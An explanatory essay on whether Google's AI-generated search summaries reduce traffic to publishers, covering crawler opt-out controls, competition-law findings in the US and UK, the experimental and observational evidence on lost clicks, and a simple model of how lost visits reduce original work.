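# Competition law and the incentive to publish when search engines answer with AI summaries

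## How search engines, publishers and AI-generated answers depend on each other

A search engine copies web pages into an index and returns links to the pages that best match a query. Publishers have long relied on those links for readers. In this debate, "publishers" means everyone who makes content available on the web, from newspapers and reference works to review sites and forums. Since 2024 Google, by far the largest search engine, has also shown AI-generated answers on some results pages. An AI model writes these answers from publishers' pages, and a reader who is satisfied with the answer may never visit those pages.

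Competition law is relevant because of Google's size. A publisher that disliked how a small search engine used its work could block that engine and lose little. Publishers and some regulators argue that hardly any publisher could block Google without serious harm to its business. They say Google can therefore use material in its answers on terms that publishers would otherwise refuse, and that this will eventually reduce the amount of original work produced. Google replies that its answers lead readers to websites and that it gives site owners ways to limit the use of their pages.

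### Content in exchange for visits

In the older arrangement, a site lets Google copy its pages using Googlebot, a crawler, which is a program that fetches web pages automatically. With more and fresher pages in its index, Google can return better results, attract more users and sell more advertising. In return, the site receives referral traffic, meaning visits through links on other services, and earns money from those visitors through advertisements or subscriptions.

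Two American newspaper companies, Helena World Chronicle and Emmerich Newspapers, described this trade when they sued Google. Their account appears in *Helena World Chronicle, LLC v. Google LLC*, the opinion in which the US District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed their suit. They quoted a Google News manager who spoke of "a balance" between what Google gains from indexing news and the traffic it gives back. They also said that Google supplies 95% of the visits that news sites get from search engines. In Emmerich's own figures, the next two search engines, DuckDuckGo and Brave, supplied 0.17% and 0.15%. When deciding whether to dismiss a case, a court assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so nobody has tested these numbers at trial.

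Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) analysed data from a set of news and press publishers for a consultation paper, *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (January 2026). It found that Google Search and Google's article feed, Discover, together accounted for 37% of the publishers' online referrals, more than all other third-party sources combined. This share is lower than the newspapers' 95% because it covers visits from anywhere online, not only from search engines.

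Google and the publishers exchanged no money. A site enters the index by leaving its pages open, and no contract promises it any traffic in return. The written terms that the newspapers could cite favoured Google. The newspapers alleged that a publisher who wants to use Google's tools for managing its presence in search must grant Google a perpetual, royalty-free licence to the content it submits. The exchange therefore lasted only as long as it suited both sides, and publishers had far more to lose. A local newspaper that leaves the index loses one of its largest sources of readers, while Google is barely affected.

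### Answers on the results page before generative AI

Google began to weaken its exchange with publishers years before it had a language model that could write answers. An ordinary search result includes a snippet, a line or two of text from the linked page. The snippet advertises the page by helping readers decide whether to click. Google's own research, published in February 2019, found that cutting back these previews reduced traffic to publishers by 45%.

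In the 2010s Google added features that used publishers' text differently. A featured snippet is a passage that Google takes from one page and displays in a box above the ordinary links. "People Also Ask" does something similar for related questions, and information panels list facts about a person, place or company. Someone who searches for how many ounces make a pound can read the answer in the box and stop there. Whether showing a page's text gains or loses the publisher a visit depends largely on whether the text leaves the reader wanting more.

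AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google usually places at the top of a results page, extend the technique behind featured snippets. Google tested them as the Search Generative Experience and launched them under the present name in 2024. A featured snippet needs one page with a neat answer, but Google can now answer questions without such a page because a language model can combine parts of several pages in new wording. Google has itself treated the summaries as a continuation of featured snippets, explaining in *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features* that the controls it built for snippets also apply to AI Overviews. AI Mode, which followed in 2025, is a conversational search interface that replies to a query with generated text instead of a ranked list.

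AI Overviews has more than 2.5 billion monthly users and AI Mode more than one billion, according to Google's June 2026 post *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) told investors that Google had combined the two into a single search experience and that AI features in Search were sending "billions of clicks" to websites every week. By October, Pichai was reporting that search queries were growing at their fastest rate in five years and that AI Mode queries were about three times as long as traditional ones, according to Kanchwala in *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*.

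These are Google's own counts, and a monthly user is anyone who used the feature at least once in the month. The CMA noted in January 2026 that AI Overviews appeared on only a minority of queries. Pichai cited billions of weekly clicks but did not say how many the same queries would have produced without the AI features, which is what publishers would most like to know. Researchers' estimates of the lost clicks vary widely.

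### From a page to a generated answer

For example, a local newspaper might report that a council has voted to close a swimming pool, and give the closing date and the cost of the repairs the council decided it could not afford.

Googlebot first reads the site's robots.txt file, a text file listing the crawlers the site wants to keep out and the pages they should not visit. If the file doesn't exclude Googlebot from the article, it requests the page from the newspaper's server much as a browser would. Rijo (2026) points out in *Explaining Googlebot* that every ordinary search listing and every source cited in an AI Overview begins with such a request. Google then processes its copy and adds it to the index, subject to any instructions in the page's code, such as a request not to index the page.

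Some days later a resident asks Google why the pool is closing and where else she can swim. Google may split her question into several searches, one on the closure and others on nearby pools and their opening hours. *AI features and your website*, Google's guide for site owners, calls this technique "query fan-out". According to the guide, a page can appear as a supporting link if Google has indexed it and it is eligible to appear in ordinary results with a snippet. There are no further technical requirements. A publisher that has done the normal work of getting into Google's results has therefore also made its pages available for AI answers, without separately deciding to.

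Google then gives the model the question and text from the pages it has retrieved. This process, called grounding, fetches web content at the time of a query so that the model can base its answer on it. Without grounding, the model would have only what it learned before its release and no information about last week's vote. Using the article, the model writes a few sentences on the cost of repairs and the closing date, then suggests two other pools. Google adds links to supporting pages, some of which its models identify while generating the answer. The page linked beside a sentence supports that sentence but may not be the page that first reported the fact.

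The resident may click through to the newspaper, but she will not if the answer has told her enough. The newspaper paid a reporter to cover the council meeting, and it earns money from the resident only if she visits its site.

Training is a different use of the same article and happens before any user enters a query. A developer runs a very large body of text through a model and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts text well. Fine-tuning is a later, smaller adjustment, for example to make the model better at summarising search results.

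A newspaper can withdraw an article from grounding, which affects Google's answers once Google has registered the change, but it cannot remove the article from a model already trained on it. The plaintiffs in the *Helena World Chronicle* case gave this point some weight. Grounding and training also threaten different kinds of work. AI answers about news depend on grounding, since no model can have been trained on this morning's events. A page on how to prune roses is more exposed to training, because a model trained on thousands of such pages may be able to answer without retrieving any of them.

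### What a site could refuse before June 2026

Until the summer of 2026, a publisher that objected to some of these uses had four main controls. Robots.txt and the noindex tag long predate AI answers. The nosnippet tag governs previews. Google made the newest control, Google-Extended, specifically for AI.

| Control | What it does | What it leaves open | What it costs in Google Search |
|---|---|---|---|
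| robots.txt rule against Googlebot | Keeps Googlebot from fetching the pages | Models that Google has already trained on the pages | The ordinary listing disappears or shrinks to a bare link |
| noindex | Keeps a page out of the index, and so out of both ordinary results and AI answers | Training and grounding outside Search, which Google handles through Google-Extended | The page vanishes from results |
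| nosnippet | Keeps the link but removes the preview text; also keeps the page's text out of AI Overviews and AI Mode | Training, and grounding outside Search | The link loses its description; Google's 2019 research found 45% less traffic with a similar display |
| Google-Extended | Refuses training of future Gemini models and grounding in the Gemini app and Vertex AI, Google's platform for developers | AI Overviews and AI Mode | No effect on ranking, according to Google |

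Most objecting publishers wanted to stay in the list of links but out of the generated answer. Only nosnippet came close to allowing this, but it also removed the preview. The CMA concluded that using nosnippet would reduce traffic, since readers would lose the text that helps them choose a link, and would probably also harm a page's ranking. It relied on the 45% figure for the size of the loss. Google published that research while campaigning against parts of the European Union's copyright directive, and it had an interest in showing that previews were valuable to publishers. The display it tested was only broadly similar to a nosnippet listing, and the test predates AI answers. Using nosnippet almost certainly reduces traffic, but the exact percentage today could be a good deal higher or lower.

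Milder versions of the same tag let a site cap the length of its previews or keep one part of a page out of them. They had the same drawback, because any limit on what the AI features could use also limited the ordinary listing. When Google first floated a new opt-out, Search Engine Journal wrote that none of the controls could "cleanly separate AI features from traditional results". Google's reason, given in its guide, is that it regards AI as integral to how Search works, so a site controls AI access the same way it controls access to Search as a whole.

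Google-Extended let publishers keep their pages out of some of Google's AI products, but not out of the AI summaries in Google Search. It is a line in robots.txt, not a separate crawler, so Googlebot still collects the pages and Google then limits how it uses them. *Explaining Google-Extended* (Rijo, 2026) compares this to shutting one valve while the main pipe stays open. A newspaper that used Google-Extended would keep a story out of the Gemini chatbot but still find it summarised above its own link in Google Search. Publishers told the CMA that they did not know how the control worked in practice, and the CMA could not establish whether it covered AI products other than those Google had named.

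The Helena plaintiffs made a stronger allegation, that a publisher who opts out of training or grounding loses its place among the top links. This fits nosnippet reasonably well, if the CMA is right about ranking, but not Google-Extended, which Google says it does not use as a ranking signal. Whether Google punishes publishers for opting out may therefore depend on which control they use.

Publishers also had to choose with incomplete information. Google counted visits from AI features in the same total as visits from ordinary results, and it did not tell sites how often their pages appeared in AI Overviews. Publishers could not lawfully find out by running automated searches, because Google's terms of service forbid that. After a site changed its preview settings, Google could take several days to several months to revisit the page and register the change.

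### Why publishers could block other AI companies

OpenAI and Anthropic run crawlers with their own names, such as GPTBot and ClaudeBot. A publisher can ask them to stay out with two lines in robots.txt, but the file has no technical force, so the block works only if the company honours it. The publisher risks little by asking, because these crawlers don't affect its place in Google's results. It can therefore refuse access first and then offer to sell it.

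According to the CMA, Google uses a single crawler, Googlebot, to gather pages for ordinary search listings, for AI Overviews and AI Mode, for the Gemini assistant and for developing the models behind them. A publisher that blocks Googlebot to prevent the AI uses also loses its ordinary listings. The CMA judged that publishers had no realistic option but to let Googlebot in. It also concluded that Google obtains material for AI answers in a way that rivals cannot match, since they have no comparable flow of visits to offer publishers in return.

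One proposed remedy is crawler separation, which would require Google to use one crawler for search indexing and another for generative AI. A site could then block the AI crawler directly. Google made several changes in 2026 but did not separate its crawlers. In June it began testing a switch, first in the UK, that removes a site from AI answers in Search without affecting its other results. The marketing agency Herdl has since described the switch reaching sites elsewhere. Googlebot still collects pages from sites that use the switch, and the switch does not affect model training.

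Two announcements in the autumn also left the crawler unchanged. In October Google said that in 2027 it would adopt a shared robots.txt signal with which a site can refuse AI training by several companies at once. According to Schwartz (2026), in *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control*, Google plans to treat that signal as though the site had blocked Google-Extended, so it will affect AI Overviews no more than Google-Extended does. In November Google published details of several crawlers and fetchers it had not documented before. Google described them as existing programs that site owners had been asking about, Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google documents a number of previously undocumented Google crawlers and fetchers*.

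### Why copyright does not settle the matter

Crawling, training and grounding all involve copying, but copyright gives publishers limited protection because it covers expression and not facts. The newspaper owns the wording of its article on the swimming pool, but anyone may restate the result of the vote, the closing date or the repair bill in other words. The US Supreme Court held in *Feist v. Rural* (1991) that the labour of gathering facts earns no copyright in the facts themselves. This is awkward for publishers because gathering facts is often the expensive part of their work.

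Copyright still offers some protection, since an answer that follows an article's wording too closely can infringe. Courts in several countries are still considering the separate question of whether a developer may copy whole works to train a model. But even if a publisher won on that question, it could still have no claim over a short answer that reports its journalists' findings in new words. This is why there is interest in competition law, which is concerned with the power of the company taking the material and much less with who owns the words.

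### Google's dominance and what the law forbids

Authorities in the US and Europe have found that Google holds that power in general search, meaning search across the whole web on any subject. In August 2024 the federal court in Washington put Google's share of American search queries at nearly 90% for 2020, and higher on phones. A year later the same court reexamined the market to decide on remedies, and found in *United States v. Google LLC* (2025) that no rival had taken market share from Google and no new competitor had entered. The court thought AI chatbots might change that, but that they were not yet close to replacing search engines.

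In Britain, the CMA's *Strategic market status investigation into Google's general search services* (2025) found that Google handled more than 90% of queries and Bing, its largest traditional rival, under 5%. The CMA's analysis included questions to AI assistants that draw on search results. ChatGPT was receiving more than a billion queries a month in the UK by June 2025, but the CMA found that people's use of assistants for such searches was still low compared with their use of Google. The European Commission had already found Google dominant in 2017, in a case about the company's shopping service.

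None of this makes Google's position unlawful. In the United States, section 2 of the Sherman Act has two requirements. The firm must have monopoly power, and it must have gained or kept that power by shutting out rivals rather than by offering a better product. A monopolist that meets only the first requirement does not violate section 2, even if it charges high prices. European Union law also permits a firm to be dominant but forbids it to abuse that position. Abuse is a broader concept than the American one because it includes unfair terms that a dominant firm imposes on its trading partners. This matters to publishers, who complain mainly about the terms on which Google takes their work.

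Lawyers have tried to fit the publishers' complaint into several established legal categories. Tying means supplying one product only if the customer also takes another. Reciprocal dealing means buying from or supplying someone only if they supply or buy something in return. This seems closer to the publishers' account, in which Google sends visits and in return requires content for its AI answers as well as for its index. Monopsony is a buyer's power to push the price it pays suppliers below the competitive level, and publishers say that Google has pushed the price of their content to zero. Each theory requires proof that Google imposes the condition or holds down the price. American judges have so far been unpersuaded, and the Helena court dismissed the newspapers' case before hearing any evidence.

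Publishers also cannot simply rely on the American finding that Google is a monopolist, because that case was about distribution. Google had paid browser developers, phone makers and wireless carriers billions of dollars to make its search engine the default, and the agreements kept rivals from reaching users. The government asked the court to make Google give publishers more choice over the use of their content, but the court refused in its remedies ruling, saying that such a remedy "bears no relationship to Google's unlawful acts".

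British law offers a way around this difficulty. Under a 2024 statute, the CMA can designate a firm as having strategic market status if it has substantial and entrenched market power and a position of strategic significance in a digital activity. The CMA can then set binding rules for the firm's behaviour, known as conduct requirements. It gave Google this status in general search in October 2025 and said that in doing so it neither found nor assumed any wrongdoing. The CMA's final *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (June 2026) obliges Google to let publishers withhold their pages from its AI answers without losing their place in ordinary search.

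## How many visits generated answers take from websites

Publishers say that AI Overviews reduce visits to their sites, but a site's own traffic figures cannot prove it. The site could record the same decline if Google changed its rankings or if readers took their questions to a chatbot. Google's published click counts don't prove or disprove the claim either, because they include no comparison with the same searches without overviews.

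Google could make that comparison by hiding overviews from a random sample of its users. Saharsh Agarwal, a researcher at the Indian School of Business, told the podcast host Seufert in *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks* that Google must have run such a test internally. Outside researchers have no access to one, so Agarwal and Ananya Sen of Carnegie Mellon University built a browser extension that could hide the overviews on volunteers' computers.

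### A randomised test of AI Overviews

Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited Americans for *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* in January 2026 through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Participants had to search mainly with Google and use Chrome as their only desktop browser. A browser extension checked their previous 20 days of browsing and screened out people who rarely used Google or seemed to use the computer mostly for paid surveys. Of 3,710 people who started the screening, 1,065 entered the study, according to the trade publication PPC Land. The researchers also removed 19 people who worked for Google as raters of search results, because their searches were unlikely to be typical.

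The extension recorded everyone's searches and clicks, and the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. The first group, of 396 people, saw Google's normal results page with any overview it contained. For the second group, of 374 people, the extension deleted each overview as the page loaded and moved the other results up to fill the gap. It sent the remaining 295 people to AI Mode for every search. The researchers observed each person for two weeks and paid a bonus to those who kept the extension installed.

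Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior*, filed their plan in a public registry the day before recruitment began. They named clicks on the results page as a main outcome and listed the subgroups they intended to examine. Registering a plan makes it harder for researchers to measure many things and report only the striking ones. Agarwal and Sen fell well short of the roughly 1,500 participants they had hoped for. But they calculated that 125 people per group would be enough to detect a change of five percentage points in clicks, and every group was more than twice that size.

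The extension recorded whether Google had supplied an overview, even when the extension then hid it. The researchers could therefore take the searches for which Google supplied an overview and compare people who saw it with people who didn't. Searches for which Google supplied no overview served as a check. The extension changed nothing on those searches, so the two groups should have clicked equally often. In the April draft of the paper, the rates were 0.63 and 0.66 clicks per search, a difference that chance could easily produce. Over 95% of people in both groups noticed no change to their results pages or were unsure, so few can have altered their behaviour to suit the researchers.

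The April draft reported that overviews reduced unpaid clicks to websites by 38%. In *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience*, Agarwal (2026) gives the figure after a June revision as 39.8%. The revised paper covers 68,089 searches, and Google supplied an overview on about 41% of them. On those searches, people clicked through to a website 0.62 times per search when the extension hid the overview and 0.37 times when they saw it. The share of these searches that ended with no click to a website was 54% with the overview hidden and 73% with it visible.

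For every 1,000 searches, that works out roughly as follows, using the April draft's rate of 0.63 clicks for searches without an overview.

| Per 1,000 Google searches | Overviews hidden | Overviews shown |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks from the 410 searches that trigger an overview | 254 | 152 |
| Clicks from the other 590 searches | 372 | 372 |
| All unpaid clicks to websites | 626 | 524 |
| Searches with an overview that end without a click | 221 | 299 |

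The 40% loss applies only to searches that show an overview. Hiding the overviews on those searches increases clicks by about two thirds, from 152 to 254, though some reports of the study have given this increase as 40%. Across all searches, the loss is about 102 clicks out of 626, or 16%.

After two weeks, the researchers swapped the groups. About 60% of participants kept the extension after receiving their final payment. Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren’t Lower Quality* reports that people clicked less when they began to see overviews and more when they stopped seeing them. This makes it very unlikely that the original difference arose because one group contained people who were already more inclined to click.

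Neither clicks on advertisements nor the number of searches changed measurably. Ad clicks were rare, at about two per hundred overview searches in the April draft, so the study could have missed a modest effect on them. In the same draft, people who saw overviews made 98 searches on average over the two weeks, and people who didn't made about five fewer, with a margin of error from about 22 fewer to 12 more. Overviews therefore had no dramatic effect on how much people searched, but they may have had a moderate one.

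### Which websites lose the clicks

More than 87% of the overviews appeared at the top of the page, above every ordinary result. Hiding one of these raised clicks by 88%, so a top-placed overview takes away nearly half of the clicks a search would otherwise produce. Overviews lower on the page had no measurable effect. Google might therefore be able to spare publishers this loss by moving overviews down. But Google decides where each overview goes, and it may place them lower on searches where people were going to click anyway. An experiment would have to vary the position at random to rule this out.

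The three highest-ranked results, the positions publishers work hardest to reach, lost the most clicks. In the April draft, the first result received 0.23 clicks per search when the extension hid an overview at the top of the page and 0.12 when people saw it.

Informational searches, in which someone wants to learn something, made up 71% of the total. Google showed an overview on 53% of them, compared with 15% of searches for a particular website and 6% of searches by people looking to buy. Only informational searches showed a clear loss, of about 0.26 clicks per search, though the samples for the other two kinds were small. So a site that explains tax rules or symptoms is probably more exposed to lost clicks than a shop is.

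Google usually responds to such figures by pointing out that overviews contain links. According to Radsch's *No Cure Without Evidence?* (2026), these links account for about 7% of outbound clicks on searches with an overview. Radsch works at the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, but Agarwal and Sen's own figure is similar, at about 8%. At 7%, the links in 410 overviews would bring websites about 11 visits. The 152 clicks in the table already include those visits, so they do not reduce the loss any further. They also suggest how few visits a publisher would forgo by withdrawing from overviews.

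### Whether users gained anything

Lost clicks may be justified if overviews improve the service by saving people effort. To test this, the researchers surveyed participants at the end of the two weeks, and about 90% of those remaining completed the survey. They rated their satisfaction with Google Search, the quality of the information and how easy it was to find. Average scores were about 4 out of 5 on all three questions, whether or not people had been seeing overviews.

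Users whose overviews were removed were just as satisfied without them. Agarwal attributes this to users reading whatever Google displays most prominently. An overview often answers their question, so they stop there, but they click a link if Google shows a list of links instead.

A survey of this kind can miss small benefits, as Agarwal conceded to Seufert. Saving fifteen seconds on a search is a gain, but few people would remember it two weeks later or change a score out of five because of it. The ratings also covered Google Search as a whole, while the extension altered only about four searches in ten. Ratings of information quality reflect what users believed, so they cannot show whether overviews left people better or worse informed. The survey could detect large differences, since scores dropped sharply among the people sent to AI Mode. It is therefore good evidence that overviews do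 not transform the experience of searching, but only weak evidence that they have no value to users.

### The AI Mode group

People sent to AI Mode clicked through to websites 0.36 times per search, compared with 0.53 for people given the normal results page. Their satisfaction was more than a point lower on the five-point scale. If Google Search is moving toward AI Mode, these figures suggest that websites will lose more visits than they have lost to overviews.

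The AI Mode results are much less reliable than the main result. Many people in this group uninstalled the extension or installed another one that made Google show plain web results again. Those who stayed probably minded AI Mode least, so the comparison with the other groups is no longer random, which is why Agarwal and Sen call the results exploratory. They also counted an opening question and all its follow-ups as one search. This tends to overstate clicks per search in AI Mode, yet the figure was still low. But the extension imposed AI Mode on every search, including those by people who only wanted to reach a familiar website. People who choose AI Mode for a complicated question may behave differently.

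### How far the experiment's results apply

The experiment measured how overviews affected about 770 paid American volunteers on desktop computers in early 2026, and included no phone searches. Radsch expects the losses to be worse on phones, where an overview fills more of the screen. This is plausible, but nobody has run the same test on phones.

Volunteers may also differ from other users. In the April draft, hiding an overview added 0.28 clicks per search among people comfortable with AI tools and 0.15 among the rest. If people who join online studies are more comfortable with AI than the public, the experiment overstates the average loss. The sample's age would bias the estimate the other way, because the effect was larger among participants over 37 and the sample, with an average age of 38, was younger than the American adult population.

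The experiment lasted only two weeks, and Google keeps changing its results page. Sen told Seufert that people might learn to scroll past overviews, which would shrink the effect, or might move to something like AI Mode, which would enlarge it. The 41% share is probably out of date. Between July and September 2026, the software company Ahrefs checked Google's American results for the names of 100 global brands and found that overviews had spread to most of them, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Overviews Have Spread To Most Big-Brand Searches*. Visits may not fall in proportion, because someone who types a brand's name usually wants its website, and the experiment found no measurable loss on such searches.

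The sample was too small to show whether some publishers lose more than others. Sen worries that small sites will suffer most, particularly if Google favours publishers it has licensing deals with, but the experiment could not test this.

### What browsing records add

Before the experiment, the most widely quoted evidence came from the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan American research organisation. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) describes the study in full. Pew recorded the browsing of 900 consenting American adults throughout March 2025. They came from a panel recruited by postal address, which makes them more representative than volunteers from a survey website. They made 68,879 different searches, about 18% of which produced an overview.

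People clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to search pages with an AI overview and on 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the overview on 1% of visits to pages that had one. They stopped browsing after 26% of visits to pages with an overview, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

Google complained of "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset". The researchers acknowledge that the study has a serious weakness because they did not control who saw an overview. Google shows overviews more often on long queries and questions, and people might click less on those searches even without an overview. The researchers adjusted for the length and form of the query and for each person's habits, and a large gap in clicks remained. But they could not adjust for every difference between searches, so they make no claim about cause.

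Pew collected the results pages on 10 and 11 April, up to six weeks after the searches, so Google may have shown some people a different page when they searched. Pew counted a click only when the next page a person visited matched a link on the page it had collected, so it will have missed some clicks. This may be one reason its click rates are so much lower than the experiment's. Its count of clicks on cited sources is probably low too, because it collected at most three sources per overview.

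Pew's main weakness is that searches with an overview may differ in other ways from searches without one. Pew's comparison can be repeated in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, using only the people who saw Google's normal page. In the April draft, they made 0.38 clicks per search with an overview and 0.63 without one, a gap of 40%. The randomised comparison in the same draft gave 38%, so differences between the two kinds of search had little influence on the result, at least in that sample. Pew's gap of about 47% is therefore likely to reflect mostly the overviews themselves.

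### What happened to Wikipedia's traffic

*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) measures visits to one large website, Wikipedia, rather than following users as browsing studies do. It compares language editions because Google made overviews a standard part of American search in May 2024 but did not bring them to the European Union until 2025. English Wikipedia has many American readers, whereas most readers of the German and French editions are in Europe. The study uses about half a million articles that exist in both English and German, and a similar number in English and French, to compare how visits from search engines to each version changed between December 2023 and December 2024.

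If overviews had no effect, visits to the English and German versions of the same article should have risen and fallen roughly together. After May 2024, visits to the English versions fell by 5.45% relative to the German ones and by 4.82% relative to the French. The researchers estimate the loss at about 100 million visits a month. These figures come from the October 2026 version of the paper. An earlier version, which measured page views, estimated a decline of about 15%, and that figure is still cited.

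The 5% fall is an average over every search visit to Wikipedia's English edition, including visits from countries without overviews, from other search engines and from searches that showed no overview, so it is not directly comparable with the experiment's 40% fall. Only about 40% of the edition's traffic comes from the United States. If American readers accounted for the whole loss, their search visits would have fallen by about 13%, not far from the experiment's 16% across all searches. The true American figure was probably lower, since Google extended overviews to Britain, India and four other countries in August 2024.

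The method assumes that nothing else pushed the English edition away from the others after May 2024. Faster adoption of chatbots by English speakers, for example, would look exactly like an effect of overviews. The researchers calculated that the most unrelated drift their result could withstand is less than half the largest change they saw between the editions before the launch. The estimate also depends on the comparison chosen. Visits to the English edition fell by 16.5% relative to the Japanese one over a shorter period. The study supports the view that overviews reduced visits to Wikipedia, but the size of the loss is quite uncertain.

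Reddit, a collection of discussion forums, seems to have gained from Google's AI overviews. The overviews can draw on most Reddit forums but not on those marked as adult, which still appear in ordinary results. In *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*, Zhang, Cui and Zhang (2026) found that after overviews expanded in August 2024, daily comments in the eligible forums rose by 12% relative to the adult ones. The increase was greatest in forums devoted to opinions and personal experience. The researchers argue that a reader can learn from a summary that people disagree about living in Paris, but still has to visit Reddit to hear from those people.

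Comments are only an indirect sign of visits, and Reddit is an unusual case. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan point out that it has a data-sharing agreement with Google and is among the sources that overviews cite most often. The extra benefit to opinion and experience forums also largely disappeared after Google introduced the conversational AI Mode. Still, the Reddit study is a reason not to assume that every publisher loses visits, or that those that do all lose the same share.

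### What the industry's own figures show

Companies that sell services to website owners publish more recent figures. These companies benefit commercially from alarming numbers because their customers are worried about search traffic.

SparkToro, which sells audience research to marketers, analysed data from the traffic-measurement company Similarweb and found that up to 68% of American Google searches in the first four months of 2026 ended without a click to a public website, according to UCLA Anderson Review. AI answers did not cause all of these searches to end without a click, though publishers often quote such figures as if they had. In the April draft of the experiment, half of all searches ended without a click even among people who never saw an overview. Searches also end this way when people check a spelling, look at the weather or rephrase the question.

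Totals for whole websites are even harder to interpret. Similarweb estimated that search traffic worldwide fell by 15% in the year to July 2025, and CJR's *Traffic Apocalypse* (2025) attributed the fall to AI search. But a fall in total traffic also includes visits lost because people asked a chatbot instead of using a search engine. Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, a period that began two years before Google launched AI Overviews.

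Figures for individual results are more useful. Ahrefs, which sells software for improving search rankings, estimated in April 2025 that overviews reduced clicks on top-ranked pages by 34.5%, and raised its estimate to 58% in February 2026. The experiment's figures for the first result imply a loss of about half, between those two estimates.

Seer Interactive, a marketing agency using its clients' data, reported that click rates on searches with overviews fell by 61% between June 2024 and September 2025. Clicks on advertisements in the same searches fell by 68%. In the experiment, overviews had no measurable effect on ad clicks, so something else was probably reducing clicks on those searches, and it may also account for part of the 61% fall. In April 2026, Seer Interactive (2026) reported that unpaid click rates had risen by 85% in the first two months of the year. An 85% rise from the September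 level would still leave the rate more than a quarter below its June 2024 level.

### Google's claim of fewer but better clicks

Google's main public reply was *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*, published in August 2025. Reid (2025), the head of Google Search, wrote that people were happier with the results and searching more than ever. Google described total unpaid clicks as "relatively stable year-over-year" and reported sending slightly more "quality clicks" than a year earlier. Search Engine Roundtable explains that Google meant clicks after which the user does not quickly go back. Google did not publish the data behind these statements.

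The experiment's findings are compatible with a stable total number of clicks, because the total equals the number of searches multiplied by the average clicks per search. If overviews reduce clicks per search by 16%, searches must grow by about a fifth to keep the total level, and Google reports rapid growth in searches.

The dispute is therefore about what caused the growth. If people search more because of AI answers, the extra searches offset some of the lost clicks. If they would have searched more anyway, publishers have missed out on visits. The experiment found no sign that overviews lead people to search more, but its estimate was imprecise and two weeks may be too short for new habits to form. It also could not show how many people would have left Google for chatbots if Google had never offered AI answers. People at Google have made roughly this argument to Seufert, asking what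 else the company could have done when ChatGPT was threatening its business. A search lost to a chatbot might have sent websites even fewer visitors than a Google search with an AI answer.

The claim about quality is easier to test. Reid has said that overviews mainly remove "bounce clicks", in which someone opens a page, sees that it is no use and leaves. If so, most of the additional clicks people made when the extension hid the overviews should have been bounce clicks. In the June revision, the researchers compared what the two groups did after clicking. About four in ten clicks that opened in the same tab led back to the results page, with or without overviews. Roughly 18% of visits in each group ended within ten seconds with no further activity, and the time people spent on the site was statistically indistinguishable between the groups.

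In the worked example, about 27 of the 152 clicks made with overviews on the page would be visits of under ten seconds. If Google's explanation were right, the share of such visits would have been much higher when the overviews were hidden. It would have been about half if all 102 additional clicks had been equally brief, and over 30% if only half of them had been. The researchers found about 18%, so most of the visits that overviews remove must be ordinary ones.

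These measures are close to Google's own definition of a quality click, so the result is hard for Google to dismiss. However, they do not record whether visitors bought something or subscribed. Overviews could still be sending websites a larger share of visitors who pay, even if the average length of a visit has not changed.

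## Why fewer visits could mean less original work

A publisher that loses visits loses income, but it will not necessarily publish less, because it might accept a smaller profit or earn money some other way. Original work declines only if generated answers also reduce what a publisher gains by improving its work, so that some reporting or testing no longer pays for itself. A small model shows how this could happen and how large the effect might be.

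### How a publisher decides what to spend

Suppose a publisher chooses the quality of its work, q. Quality means anything that costs money and attracts readers, such as more reporting or more careful checking. Without generated answers, the site would draw a·q visits, where a is the number of visits each unit of quality brings. Generated answers take away a share s of those visits, leaving a·q·(1 − s). Each visit earns the publisher r from advertisements or subscriptions. Producing the work costs c·q²/2, where a higher c means quality is more expensive. Because q is squared, each improvement costs more than the one before, as it would for a publisher that makes the cheapest improvements first.

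The publisher's profit, before fixed costs such as rent, is

r·a·q·(1 − s) − c·q²/2

One more unit of quality always brings in r·a·(1 − s). It costs c·q, which is small at first and grows as q grows. The publisher keeps improving its work until the next unit would cost as much as it earns, which happens when

q = r·a·(1 − s)/c

Quality therefore falls in proportion to the visits lost. Putting this value of q into the profit formula gives a profit of (r·a·(1 − s))²/2c. Profit falls by a larger proportion than quality because the publisher loses readers to the generated answers and then loses more because its weaker work attracts fewer people.

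Suppose a publisher gets half its visits from search. If 41% of searches show an overview and those searches lose 40% of their clicks, as in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, then s is 0.5 × 0.41 × 0.40, or about 8%. Quality falls by about 8%, and profit before fixed costs falls by about 16% (1 − 0.918²).

Suppose this publisher used to take in $200,000 a year, spend $100,000 on its work and pay $90,000 in fixed costs, leaving $10,000. With overviews, it takes in about $169,000 and cuts spending on its work to about $84,000. The remaining $84,000 or so doesn't cover the fixed costs, so the publisher eventually closes. A similar publisher with fixed costs of $50,000 stays open but produces slightly weaker work. Sites near break-even close first, and readers then lose all of their work rather than just 8% of its quality.

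The result depends heavily on where a publisher's readers come from.

| Illustrative publisher | Visits from search | Its searches that show an overview | Fall in quality | Fall in profit before fixed costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper with many loyal readers | 20% | 41% | 3% | 6% |
| The example above | 50% | 41% | 8% | 16% |
| Site that answers informational searches | 50% | 53% | 11% | 20% |
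| Site that relies on search and always appears below an overview | 80% | 100% | 32% | 54% |

### How much depends on the assumptions

The example assumes that clicks are spread evenly across searches, so that the 41% of searches with an overview would otherwise supply 41% of a site's search visits. This was true on average in the experiment, but it will be wrong for many individual sites. The example also applies a result from desktop computers to visits from all devices.

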